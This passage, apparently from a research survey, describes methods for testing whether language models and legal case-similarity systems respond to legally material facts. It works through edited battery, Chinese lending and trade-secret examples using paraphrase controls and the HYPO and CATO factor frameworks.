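
The researchers compare the two edits on each triplet to see whether chance could explain the excess. Suppose 14 triplets change under both the intent edit and the paraphrase. Then 70 change only under the intent edit and 8 only under the paraphrase. If the two edits were equally disruptive, those 78 triplets would split roughly in half, so chance is a very poor explanation for the 70 to 8 split. For names, suppose 10 triplets change under both edits. Then 15 change only under the name edit and 12 only under the paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

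The 95% confidence intervals are about 23 to 39 points for intent and −4 to 7 points for names, so the test rules out a large effect of names but not a small one.

Under the answer key, removing intent should move choices from B to C. Of the 150 triplets that started at B, the intent edit moved 76 to C and the paraphrase moved 12, a difference of 64 triplets, or 43 percentage points. In the other direction, the intent edit moved 8 choices and the paraphrase moved 10, so removing intent produced no more wrong-way changes than rewording alone. If most of the excess changes had gone the wrong way, the model would have been sensitive to the edit without following the law.

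Using one paraphrase for both edits is a simplification. The intent edit replaces a 12-word sentence and the name edit replaces only four words, so the name edit should have its own, shorter paraphrase. That paraphrase would probably change fewer than 22 answers, so the excess for names would be larger.

The paraphrase also cannot rule out every alternative explanation. The stumble removes the trainer's intent, but it also turns the anchor into a story about an accident, like candidate C. A further edit could include the stumble but keep the intent, so that the a­ct is still a battery: "He tripped over his lace, got up and gripped her forearm hard." If this edit moves choices toward C as much as the original stumble does, the model is reacting to the stumble and not to the missing intent.

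### Order, chance and related cases

The battery test presents the candidates in both orders, and studies of other tasks suggest that this precaution is necessary. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 model configurations difficult appeal cases with arguments for both parties, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. Only eight configurations consistently favoured the first or second party, so checking for a general preference for one position would miss much of the problem. In a test of three models, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reported inconsistent judgments in 25% to 76% of pairs after a reversal.

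Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels a constant advantage for the first position, but averaging the answers can still understate an edit's effect. Suppose an edit raises the model's leaning toward B from 1 to 2 in log-odds. Without any order effect, the share of B answers would rise from 73% to 88%. If coming first adds 3 to a candidate's log-odds and coming second subtracts 3, the average share over both orders rises only from 55% to 63%. *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a method for correcting such effects, found a similar loss in real data. For Llama-4-Scout, averaging over both orders gave only 54% of the sensitivity that *OSCAR* estimated after accounting for position.

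Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 hard legal questions, 20 times each, at temperature zero. The models, all now outdated, gave conflicting answers to 10.6% to 50.4% of the questions. Researchers should therefore rerun the unedited triplets to measure how often the choice changes by chance.

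However, reruns cannot replace the paraphrase. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two tests. In the battery figures, the name edit's 25 changed choices out of 200 would look like a real effect if rerunning the original triplets changed 9, but not when compared with the paraphrase's 22.

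The number of triplets can overstate the evidence. If the researchers made the 200 triplets from 40 anchors, five to an anchor, one odd anchor could affect five results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence, and found that they were three times as large as the ordinary ones on one reading test. In the battery example, a correlation of 0.5 between triplets with the same anchor would widen the interval for intent to roughly 18 to 44 points. Asking each question 20 times doesn't produce 4,000 independent observations either. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes clustered errors for this reason. A bootstrap can handle both problems by redrawing whole anchors with all their edits and answers.

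### When a paraphrase changes the law

Paraphrase controls are also feasible in law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found that rewording a human-rights question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, while changing the treaty article changed 31.0% to 58.6%. Baral (2026) acknowledges the lack of a paraphrase control as a limitation of *LexFlip*.

Yang and colleagues concede that a paraphrase is only one possible baseline and may not fully preserve meaning. New wording can make a patient seem less reliable in a medical description or change a material fact in a legal one. "She told him not to touch her" could become "She said she would rather he didn't touch her", which sounds more like a preference than a refusal. If "turned it hard" becomes "turned it firmly", the anchor loses its main sign of carelessness and much of its negligence claim.

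Paraphrases like these change more answers than a control should, so a real effect has to be larger to stand out. If the intent edit changes no more answers than the paraphrase, the researcher cannot conclude that the model ignores intent, because it may have responded correctly to legal differences in both texts. Lawyers should therefore check the paraphrases as carefully as the target edits, and each sentence should preferably have several paraphrases. If one changes far more choices than the others, it may have accidentally changed the legal meaning of the facts.

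The question needs rewording too, because *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models gave inconsistent answers to variants of a question about the ordinary meaning of legal language.

A second baseline can show whether the result depends on the choice of control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted the word "standing" where other versions had "White" or "Black", and this placebo moved the average score less than either word. Yang and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence before each patient description. Against that baseline, many of the style edits looked significant, probably because they changed far more text than the added sentence. The gender edits still had no significant effect.

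In law, even an added sentence needs to be checked for legal relevance. "The gym was crowded that evening" affects how careful a trainer should be, but "The gym had opened in 2015" does not.

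## Chinese lending cases compared in threes

The battery triplet is fictional, but *CAIL2019-SCM* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced 8,964 real triplets in Chinese for the Chinese AI and Law Challenge, a competition that began in 2018. Each triplet consists of three descriptions of facts from published judgments about private lending, such as a loan from one individual to another. The question in *LAiW*, whether B or C is more similar to A, comes from this collection.

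Two loan disputes may have little in common apart from the loan, and Xiao and colleagues wanted triplets whose cases were similar enough to be worth comparing. They first annotated nine features of each case, which they call elements:

- the kind of lender and borrower (a person, a company or another organisation)
- the guarantee, if any
- the purpose of the loan
- the lending intention
- the method of calculating interest
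- the interest rate
- the way the lender handed over the money
- the way the borrower repaid it
- the form of the agreement

These facts recur in lending disputes, but not all of them are conditions of a legal rule. "Lending intention" is also narrower than intent in battery. Its main values are regular lending and "transfer loan", which probably means lending out borrowed money.

Xiao and colleagues then picked cases that were similar both in these elements and in wording, as measured by TF-IDF. At least three legal professionals judged each triplet and agreed on an answer. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed at first.

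### What systems score on the triplets

Xiao and colleagues trained three neural networks on 5,102 of the triplets. Each network turns the three descriptions into embeddings and learns how to compare them. On 1,536 test triplets, the networks' choices matched the lawyers' 67.3% to 69.5% of the time, and the best competition team reached 72.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. On a separate set of 1,500 triplets, the same networks scored about 62%, so scores from different parts of the collection are not comparable.

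Specialised systems have improved only slightly since 2019. *Legal Document Similarity Matching Based on Ensemble Learning* (2024) reports 74.5% on the test set, and *Chinese Legal Case Similarity Matching Based on Text Importance Extraction* (2025) reports 75.1%, the highest score found in a limited search.

Early chatbots did much worse. *LAiW* tested 18 models on 260 of the triplets without training them on the task. GPT-4 was right 56.9% of the time. ChatGLM-6B, a much smaller model, scored 55.0%, and its other published scores show that it gave the same letter every time. That letter was correct for 143 triplets. GPT-4 got only five more right, and its published scores are consistent with it giving that letter 245 times. Several models trained for law hardly ever returned a usable letter.

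A model like this would give misleading results in an editing test. Its answer would stay the same when a name changed, which looks like good legal judgment, but also when a material fact changed. Asking in both orders exposes the problem.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the limited search found no score for a recent chatbot on these triplets. The nearest recent figures come from *PoliLegalLM* (2026), which gives GPT-5 a score of 40.7 out of 100 in the "discrimination" category of another Chinese benchmark, *LexEval* (2024). That category has two tasks, finding the most relevant case in a list and correcting errors in legal documents, and GPT-5's low score could come from either.

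### Why accuracy does not identify the facts

A system that agreed with the lawyers on 75% of the triplets might be comparing elements such as interest rates and guarantees, or it might only be matching words. Xiao and colleagues selected cases for both kinds of overlap and did not separate them, so the candidate that shares more of A's wording will often share more of its elements too. The system can't use topic as a cue, though, because all three cases are about loans.

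The lawyers' answers record which candidate is closer but not why. With no legal issue named, two lawyers could both choose B, one because of the guarantee and the other because of the interest rate. *An interpretability framework for Similar case matching* (2023) also notes that research on the task still lacks explanations for its results.

It would help to report accuracy separately for triplets in which B shares more elements with A but C shares more words. A system that matches words would do badly on those triplets, but a high score would still not show which element mattered.

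### Turning a lending triplet into a probe

The following triplet is invented, but it uses the annotated elements. Case A is the anchor:

> On 6 May 2016, Wang Jun lent Liu Bo 200,000 yuan by bank transfer to stock his hardware shop. Liu signed a note promising to repay the money in a year with interest of 1.5% a month, but he has paid nothing.

Case B:

> Zhao Min gave her cousin 60,000 yuan in cash for his wedding. They agreed by text message that he would pay it back with 14% annual interest. He stopped paying after two months.

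Case C:

> Sun Lei lent Guo Tao 200,000 yuan by bank transfer to stock his paint shop. Guo signed a note promising to repay the money with 40% annual interest, but he has paid nothing.

The question is which case is closer to A on whether a court will award all the agreed interest. Xiao and colleagues sort interest rates into three main brackets that match the limits in Chinese law at the time: up to 24% a year, 24% to 36%, and above 36%. Courts enforced interest up to 24%, and borrowers could reclaim any interest they had paid above 36%. Between the two limits, courts would neither order payment nor reverse it.

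Liu's rate of 1.5% a month is 18% a year, so Wang can recover all of the interest, as Zhao can in B. Case C is closer to A than B is in nearly every other respect, including the purpose of the loan, the bank transfer, the signed note and the wording. The researcher now changes Liu's rate to put A in the same interest bracket as C.

| Edit to the anchor | Effect on the claim for interest | Expected move |
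|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a month becomes 3.5% a month | 42% a year, above both limits | toward C |
| 1.5% a month becomes 1.7% a month | 20.4% a year, still fully enforceable | little or none |
| 1.5% a month becomes 18% a year | the same rate | none |
| Wang Jun becomes Chen Hao, and Liu Bo becomes Xu Feng | none | none |
| 6 May 2016 becomes 17 May 2016 | none | none |

A system that follows the law on interest should choose B for the original anchor and C after the first edit, while one that goes by general resemblance should choose C both times. The first edit changes one digit, and the new rate doesn't repeat any number from C. If the edited rate were "40% a year", the anchor would share a phrase with C, and a system that matches words would also move toward C.

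A finer test is to raise the monthly rate by 0.2 points from two different starting points. Raising it from 1.5% to 1.7% has no effect on whether the interest is enforceable, but raising it from 1.9% to 2.1% takes the annual rate from 22.8% to 25.2%, across the first limit. If the second edit moves the system's leaning much further than the first, the system is probably responding to the legal limit. If both move it about equally, the system may only be comparing the size of the numbers.

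Editing dates in lending cases requires care because dates determine when a loan is due and whether the lender has sued in time. The safest edit moves every date in the anchor by the same few days. Moving this loan to 2021 would be a material edit because China replaced the old interest limits with a lower cap in August 2020, and this loan's 18% annual rate would exceed it.

To do the same with a real triplet, researchers would first have to annotate the elements again, because the published entries, as *LAiW* describes them, contain only the three descriptions. They would then find an element on which A agrees with B but not with C, and change it everywhere it appears in A. Judgments that include the interest rate often include the total owed too, so a change to the rate would require a matching change to the total.

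The lawyers' original answer no longer applies after the edit. They judged the cases as a whole, and changing one of nine elements may not make C the closer case overall. New lawyers could judge the edited triplet, or the issue could be named in the question, as it is here. If it is named, lawyers should judge the unedited triplet again too.

The system must also read the edited fact. Most of the descriptions are longer than 512 characters, which is about as much as systems built on BERT, an early language model, can read at once. An edit after that point cannot change their choice. The 2025 system with the highest score shortens each case before comparing it by keeping the passages that a clustering method rates as most representative, so it might discard an unusual fact that decides the case. Before concluding that such a system ignores interest rates, a researcher should check that the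 text it reads includes the rate.

### Separating legal from factual likeness

In the lending triplet, one candidate resembles the anchor in law and the other in its circumstances. *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a criminal example with the same structure. In the anchor case, the police find methamphetamine and ketamine in a safe in the defendant's rented house. In the first candidate, they find methamphetamine in the front compartment of an electric bicycle. In the second, they search a rented house and find guns and ammunition in a safe.

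According to Xu and colleagues, existing language models rate the gun case as fairly similar to the first case because the descriptions share so much text. Legal experts labelled it a mismatch because possessing guns and possessing drugs fall under different articles of China's criminal law. They labelled the bicycle case a match, although most of its details differ from the first case.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LeCaRDv2*, built this distinction into the labels of a large search collection, with 800 criminal cases as queries and 55,192 candidates. Annotators compared the key circumstances of two cases, meaning the important facts, and separately their key elements, which are the legal concepts that those facts satisfy. The combinations give four labels:

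| | Circumstances differ | Circumstances alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Elements differ** | 1 | 2 |
| **Elements alike** | 3 | 4 |

The labels rank legal similarity above factual similarity, since a case that shares only the elements with the query gets a 3 and one that shares only the circumstances gets a 2. A researcher could take one candidate with each of these labels and ask which is closer to the query. This triplet would separate the two kinds of similarity better than the lending triplets do, even before any facts are edited.

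The labels also help predict the effect of an edit. On this scale, the gun case would presumably get a 2 and the bicycle case a 3.

| Version of the query | Guns in a safe | Drugs on a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in a safe at home (original) | 2 | 3 |
| Guns in a safe at home | 4 | 1 |
| Drugs in a coat at a railway station | 1 | 3 |

Replacing the drugs with guns should move the choice from the bicycle case to the safe case. Moving the drugs to the coat changes several facts but not the offence, so the choice should stay with the bicycle case. This is a more demanding control than changing a name, because the altered facts are prominent in the story. As with the interest rate, the new wording should not copy a candidate. The edited query could mention "a rifle and cartridges" where the candidate has "1 long gun" and "4 ammunition".

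Three legal experts annotated each pair of cases in *LeCaRDv2*, and their scores for overall relevance were averaged. Their agreement on those scores was 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the four published labels were averaged the same way, a 3 may come from experts who answered 2, 3 and 4 and so disagreed about both the elements and the circumstances. Researchers should use only the pairs on which all three experts chose the same label.

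### Which facts count as relevant

*LeCaRDv2* has separate labels for similarity in sentencing and in procedure. A defendant's surrender to the police, for example, counts toward the sentencing label but doesn't change the offence.

*LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) makes a similar distinction in LEGAR BENCH, a Korean benchmark drawn from 1.2 million criminal cases. Under its standard definition, two cases are relevant to each other if they involve the same offence under the same provision. One query concerns a man who sold faked sexual images. A case in which the defendant posted such images without seeking money does not match, because the offence in the query requires a profit motive.

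The stricter definition also counts facts that could affect the judgment or sentence. Selling a few faked images for $20 and selling hundreds for thousands of dollars are the same offence, but under the stricter definition the two cases are not very similar. Editing a case to raise the number of images should therefore change the similarity choice under the stricter definition but not under the standard one. The answer key has to include the definition used.

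The stricter labels are also less certain. Five legal experts defined the factors that matter for each offence, but GPT-4o applied them to about 170,000 cases. If GPT-4o misread a fact, a system that read it correctly could lose points.

*MUSER* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) scores candidate private lending cases on facts (up to 3 points), the issue in dispute (up to 3) and shared statutory articles (2 points if the articles affected the judgment). To count as relevant, a candidate needs at least 7 of the 8 points, which requires similar key facts, the same main dispute and a shared article that affected both results. The less important facts, called general facts, are worth one point, so a candidate can differ in all of them and still be relevant.

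*MUSER* gives the calculation of interest as an example of a general fact. Yet it describes two cases with similar repayment agreements that are not strongly relevant to each other, because one depends on the legal limit on interest rates. In the lending probe, too, the rate is material only because the question is about interest. If the question were whether Liu owes the 200,000 yuan at all, changing the rate should make no difference.

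### Search systems trained on legal facts

Some search systems try to make legal facts count for more than wording. Kim and colleagues' system learns to generate the legal elements of a case and then looks for cases that contain them. They found that generating a date or place first could misdirect the search, so they trained the system to start with legally informative words.

Under the standard definition, 68% of the system's top five results were relevant, compared with 51% for BM25, which matches words. Under the stricter definition, the figures were 35% and 34%. Training on legal elements therefore helped the system find cases involving the same offence, but it gave almost no advantage when relevance also depended on finer facts.

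Xu and colleagues' system learns to predict which articles of law apply to a case while it learns to match cases. It compares two sentences partly by the articles they relate to, so a sentence about drugs and one about guns should look different even if they are otherwise worded the same. The system outperformed earlier ones by up to 7% in relative terms.

*MUSER* includes a simpler method that compares only the annotated labels of two cases. It put more relevant cases in the top five than BM25 did (77% against 64%). A new name or date cannot affect this method unless it changes a label, and anyone can calculate the effect of changing a label. But human annotators assign the labels, partly from the court's own opinion, which doesn't exist yet when a lawyer is preparing a case. Models predicted the labels poorly, especially for the issues in dispute.

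These results come from unedited cases, so they don't show whether a system responds to the right fact. For systems that give each candidate a similarity score $s$, the test is easy to run. If $A'$ is the edited anchor, the movement toward C is

$$\Delta=\bigl[s(A',C)-s(A',B)\bigr]-\bigl[s(A,C)-s(A,B)\bigr].$$

The researcher compares $\Delta$ for the target edit with $\Delta$ for a paraphrase. This is especially important for embeddings, whose scores often barely change after small edits. Changes in rank are harder to interpret, because a tiny change in score can move a candidate hundreds of places among a million cases, while a large change may not move it at all in a list of ten.

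The limited search found no published study that edits the facts of a case and measures the effect on a legal triplet or a search ranking. The closest is the test by Chen and colleagues, which measures predictions of statutes. It is therefore unknown whether changing the interest rate would affect the choices of the systems that score 75% on the lending triplets.

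## Trade-secret factors as an answer key

The lawyers who judged the lending triplets recorded which candidate was closer but not why. By contrast, researchers who study American trade-secret law have, since the 1980s, listed the facts that matter in these disputes, noted which side each fact helps, and written rules for using those facts to compare cases. With the list and the rules, an experimenter can work out how deleting a fact should reorder the precedents before testing a model.

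A trade secret is information, such as a formula or a production method, that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't have it. The owner can sue anyone who acquires or uses it wrongfully. Much of the argument in court is about how carefully the owner (the plaintiff) guarded the secret and how the defendant got it.

### HYPO and its dimensions

HYPO, a program from the University of Massachusetts, argued trade-secret disputes by citing past cases. In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) explain that it compared cases along dimensions, which are respects in which the facts can strengthen or weaken one side's position. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff has disclosed the secret. It applies only if there was at least one disclosure, and each further disclosure weakens the plaintiff's position. Another dimension is whether those outsiders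 promised to keep the secret.

To find precedents, HYPO lists the dimensions of the current case and looks for past cases that share them. One precedent is more on point than another if it shares everything with the current case that the other shares, and something else as well. Let $C$, $P$ and $Q$ be the sets of dimensions in the current case and in two precedents. Then $P$ is more on point than $Q$ if

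$$Q\cap C\subsetneq P\cap C.$$

If each precedent shares a dimension with the current case that the other doesn't, HYPO does not rank them. This avoids weighing one dimension against another, but it means the rule often gives no answer.

Ashley and Rissland's example comes from a 1971 lawsuit in which Crown Industries accused the Kawneer company of copying its hydraulic power pack for automatic doors. Crown had disclosed the design to a few outsiders. HYPO's closest precedents were two cases that the defendant had won. In one of them, *Midland-Ross*, the owner had disclosed its secret to 100 people. The court in Crown's case also relied on *Midland-Ross*, which is encouraging, though it is only one case.

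In a third precedent, *Data General*, the owner won despite disclosing the secret to 6,000 people, all of whom had agreed to keep it confidential. The outsiders in Crown's case had made no such agreement, so HYPO did not count *Data General* among the closest precedents. Ashley and Rissland then changed that one fact, making the outsiders agree to confidentiality. *Data General* now shared two dimensions with Crown's case, while *Midland-Ross* shared only one, so *Data General* became the most on-point precedent and the plaintiff's argument became much stronger.

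The battery and lending triplets need this kind of edit, one with a known effect on the ranking. The ranking does not show who should win. Prakken, a researcher in law and computing, points out that HYPO and its successor CATO generated debates and did not compute a winner.

### Hypotheticals as edited cases

HYPO itself could suggest which fact to add. The program is named after hypotheticals, the invented variations on a case that judges and law professors use to test an argument. In *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered whether a city could display a nativity scene at Christmas. During oral argument, the justices asked about a nativity scene without Santa Claus, one barely visible on a Christmas tree, and a display of just three camels and a star.

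*Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes how HYPO creates hypotheticals by changing the facts of a case. The first use it lists for them is to test how sensitive an argument is to the presence or absence of certain facts. Researchers who edit case facts for a language model similarly test how sensitive the model's choice is to those facts.

HYPO creates many of its hypotheticals by moving a case along one dimension. In an invented dispute, *Widget-King v. Cupcake*, the plaintiff has disclosed its secret to no outsiders. HYPO adds five disclosures so that the disclosure dimension applies, then raises the number to 150 to exceed the 100 in *Midland-Ross*, where the owner lost. Widget-King can still cite *Data General*, which involved 6,000 disclosures, and that comparison becomes stronger if HYPO also makes every outsider sign a nondisclosure agreement. HYPO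 can also choose a number without consulting the precedents, but then nobody can predict what they imply for the new case.

A researcher could use the same sequence on a language model. The anchor would be Widget-King's case, and the candidates would be one case in which the owner told nobody and another in which the owner told 100 people. As the number of people told in the anchor rises from 0 to 5 and then to 150, the model's leaning should move toward the second candidate and never back. If it moves back and forth, the model is probably reacting to the particular numbers.

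### CATO's 26 factors

In the 1990s, Vincent Aleven and Kevin Ashley built CATO, a program that teaches law students to argue from cases. It replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present in a case or absent. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) reports a controlled experiment in which CATO taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor.

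According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), the factors draw largely on the Restatement of Torts, which is also the source of the battery definition, and thirteen favour each side. Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for internal signals of the factors in language models, and their paper, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, lists all 26. The factors are numbered F1 to F27, with no F9.

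| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2: defendant paid plaintiff's employee to change sides | F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations with defendant |
| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3: defendant's employee had developed plaintiff's product alone |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | F5: the agreement did not specify what was confidential |
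| F7: plaintiff's former employee brought development materials along | F10: plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders |
| F8: access to the information saved defendant time or expense | F11: the information is about customers and suppliers |
| F12: the outsiders had to keep it confidential | F16: reverse engineering could reveal the information |
| F13: the parties had a non-competition agreement | F17: defendant developed its product independently |
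| F14: defendant used restricted materials | F19: plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15: only plaintiff made the product | F20: competitors knew the information |
| F18: the two products are identical | F23: plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | F24: public sources contained the information |
| F22: defendant used invasive techniques | F25: defendant did reverse-engineer the information |
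| F26: defendant used deception | F27: plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum |

Facts come in degrees, so someone has to decide when a factor applies. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes several ways of deciding. Many factors are yes-or-no questions, as were 10 of the 13 HYPO dimensions it counts. Others need a threshold. For example, F10 would be present after many disclosures to outsiders but not after a few. F8 involves a trade-off, because a defendant who saved little time may still have saved a lot of money.

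These decisions affect the answer key. If five disclosures already count as F10, raising the number to 150 doesn't change CATO's list of factors, although it weakens the plaintiff's case along HYPO's dimension. If the threshold lies between 5 and 150, the same edit adds F10 to the list.

Deleting a fact is also different from denying it. Security measures are the only subject with a factor for each side. Deleting a sentence about a locked safe removes F6, while replacing it with one saying that the plaintiff left the formula on a desk probably also adds F19. No factor covers the lack of a nondisclosure agreement, so deleting the agreement gives the same list of factors as saying that the defendant refused to sign one, even though a court might care about the refusal.

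### Predicting the effect of a deleted fact

Suppose the current case has F1, F4 and F6. This invented version devotes one sentence to each factor:

> Harlow Coatings had a secret method for hardening paint. It explained the method to Brandt, a furniture maker, while they were negotiating a licence. Brandt signed an agreement to keep the method confidential. Harlow kept the written instructions in a locked safe. Harlow says Brandt later used the method without permission.

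In Precedent P, which has F4 and F6, a dairy locked up its yoghurt recipe, and a technician who had signed a nondisclosure agreement used it in his own business. In Precedent Q, which has F1 and F6, a toy maker explained its moulding process to a retailer while negotiating a sale, but kept visitors out of the moulding room.

P shares the agreement (F4) and the security measures (F6) with Harlow's case, and Q shares the negotiations (F1) and the security measures. Neither set contains the other, so the precedents are unranked. The researcher then deletes F4 by replacing the sentence about the agreement with "Brandt had made furniture in Ohio for many years", which has the same number of words and no legal weight. P now shares only F6, while Q still shares F1 and F6, so Q is more on point.

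| Factor removed from the current case | Shared with P | Shared with Q | More on point |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | F4, F6 | F1, F6 | neither |
| F4, nondisclosure agreement | F6 | F1, F6 | Q |
| F1, disclosure in negotiations | F4, F6 | F6 | P |
| F6, security measures | F4 | F1 | neither |

The key has no correct answer for which precedent a model should choose before the facts are edited, so the researcher has to measure the model's leaning, as with the damages edit in the battery case. The F4 edit should move the model toward Q and the F1 edit should move it toward P, so a model that moves toward Q after any edit would fail on F1.

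The F6 edit instead tests whether a model matches cases by likely outcome or by shared factors. Deleting Harlow's security measures clearly weakens its claim, but because both precedents have such measures, the deletion doesn't make either one a closer match. If the defendant had won in Q and the plaintiff in P, a model that matched by likely outcome would move toward Q after this edit, while one that compared shared factors should not.

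Some factors come with others. Someone who signs a nondisclosure agreement usually knows that the information is confidential, so an annotator might mark F21 wherever F4 appears. In that case, the edit removes both factors and Q still comes out ahead. A product that the defendant has reverse-engineered (F25) must be reverse-engineerable (F16), so no edit can remove F16 and keep F25.

### When another fact can take its place

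Two different facts can play the same part in an argument, but a count of shared factors misses this. CATO represents such similarities with a hierarchy, which Ashley and Aleven described in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997). In a recent version, the factors sit below 11 intermediate concerns, such as whether the defendant used questionable means. Those concerns sit below five issues, such as whether the information is a trade secret. Each upward link is either strong or weak.

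Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turn arguments about this hierarchy into exact rules. They begin with distinctions, the differences that make a precedent a worse guide to the current case. There are two kinds:

- a factor that helped the precedent's winner and is missing from the current case
- a factor that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the current case

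In their example, the plaintiff in the precedent took no security measures and lost. The plaintiff in the current case also took no security measures (F19) and had waived confidentiality (F23), but the defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21). F21 is a distinction because it favors the plaintiff and was absent from the precedent. F23 is a difference but not a distinction, because it makes the defendant's case even stronger than in the precedent.

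A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if the other case has no effective support for some concern or issue that the distinguishing factor supports. Weak support does not count as effective when a factor for the other side, in the same case, has strong links to that concern. An opponent can downplay the distinction if the other case has a different factor that supports the same concern or issue. A distinction is significant if one lawyer can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. In the example, F21 is significant because nothing else in the precedent suggests that the defendant had notice of confidentiality.

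For an answer key, this means some edits can remove a factor without changing the choice. In another invented triplet, the plaintiff took security measures in all three cases. In precedent P, the defendant got the secret by deception and lost. In precedent Q, the defendant developed the product independently and won. The anchor is about a chemical formula, and the researcher edits only how the defendant got it.

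| How the defendant got the formula | Factors | Shared with P | Shared with Q | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| posed as a safety inspector | F6, F26 | F6, F26 | F6 | P |
| photographed it from a hired plane | F6, F22 | F6 | F6 | P |
| worked it out in its own laboratory | F6, F17 | F6 | F6, F17 | Q |

In the second version, the deception is gone and the anchor shares as many factors with P as with Q. But aerial photography and deception are both questionable means, so the missing deception is not a significant distinction from P. The difference from Q is significant because nothing in Q suggests that the defendant did anything improper. A model that only counted shared factors would lose its preference for P, but one that also accounted for why deception mattered would keep it. The candidate precedents have to include their outcomes, because the significance of a distinction depends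 on who won.

The rule is strict and can give debatable answers, because an opponent needs only one shared concern to downplay a distinction. In Harlow's case, the nondisclosure agreement and the safe are both evidence of efforts to keep the method secret. If the safe counts as effective support for that concern, removing the agreement does not create a significant distinction from the dairy case. But the agreement was also the only express promise of confidentiality, and many lawyers would give that more weight than the safe. A researcher who uses the rule should have lawyers check such items, or leave them out.

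### What language models do with factor lists

Zhang and colleagues tested six model configurations on three tasks of 253 items each. The models had to find all the distinctions between two cases, judge a single distinction, and find all the significant distinctions. Each case was a list of four factors, and the prompts included the definitions and a worked example. A program generated the cases and computed the correct answers from the rules.

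| Model | Finding distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

All six date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

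The scores in the last column are low partly because an answer counts only if the whole set is right. Zhang and colleagues print the reasoning for only one item, which has four distinctions. If a model judged four distinctions independently, each with the accuracy in the middle column, the thinking version of Qwen3 would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would get all four right about 72% of the time, but it scored only 23%. This comparison is rough because the items differ between the tasks, but GPT-5 seems to have had trouble combining the steps, not just making the individual judgments.

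It is also not quite clear what the middle column measures. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the answers to two questions, whether a lawyer can emphasise the distinction and whether an opponent can downplay it, but in the prompt they print, they ask only whether the distinction is significant.

In one of its errors, gpt-oss-120b classified the current case's identical products (F18) as a significant distinction because it found nothing in the precedent to suggest improper means. It had missed the precedent's invasive techniques (F22), which point to them. The same oversight would lead a model to the wrong choice in the aerial photography example.

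Zhang and colleagues also report that models reasoned for longer when they were wrong. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. They call the pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned slightly less on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Difficult items could make a model both reason longer and fail more often, so the pattern doesn't mean that long reasoning causes mistakes. Qwen3 also did far better with its thinking mode than without it.

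These tasks measure how well a model applies rules it has just been given. None involves a similarity choice, and no model had to read a story. Still, a model with a perfect score on the first task can compare two lists without error, so it can presumably also work out which of two precedents shares more with a third case. A researcher could therefore give the model the Harlow triplet twice, once as factor lists with the ordering rule and once as stories. If the model chooses Q after the F4 edit with lists but not with stories, it either missed a fact in the text or compared the stories by something other than the factors. Asking it whether Brandt signed an agreement would help to tell which.

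The scores on the third task are a reason to interpret the aerial photography edit cautiously. A model that stops choosing P after that edit may be comparing surface details, or it may be misjudging legal significance.

### Who decides what is relevant

A factor list settles in advance which facts count. When the list is used as an answer key, a model's response to an unlisted fact is scored as an error, even if a good lawyer would have noticed the same fact. HYPO's designers treated a fact as relevant if a court had decided a trade-secret claim and expressly noted the fact in its opinion. Under this standard, a new kind of fact can't count until a court has mentioned it.

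The list can also miss common-sense conclusions. Rissland and Ashley imagine a plaintiff who has told its secret to 10 million people, all of whom promised to keep quiet. HYPO can generate that case, but it does not contain the knowledge that such information is no longer secret. It does encode that the number of disclosures and the promises of secrecy favor opposite sides, and that an extreme value on one dimension may make the conflict moot.

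The survey by Rissland and colleagues includes two deeper criticisms. They acknowledge that similarity in law is not static and can depend on a person's viewpoint and desired outcome, which is hard to reconcile with a single correct ordering. They also cite Hafner and Berman, who argued in 2002 that interpreting cases requires reasoning about the purposes and policies behind the law. CATO's hierarchy partly addresses this by recording why a factor matters, but it does not specify, for example, how a court should weigh protecting inventors against employees' freedom to change jobs.

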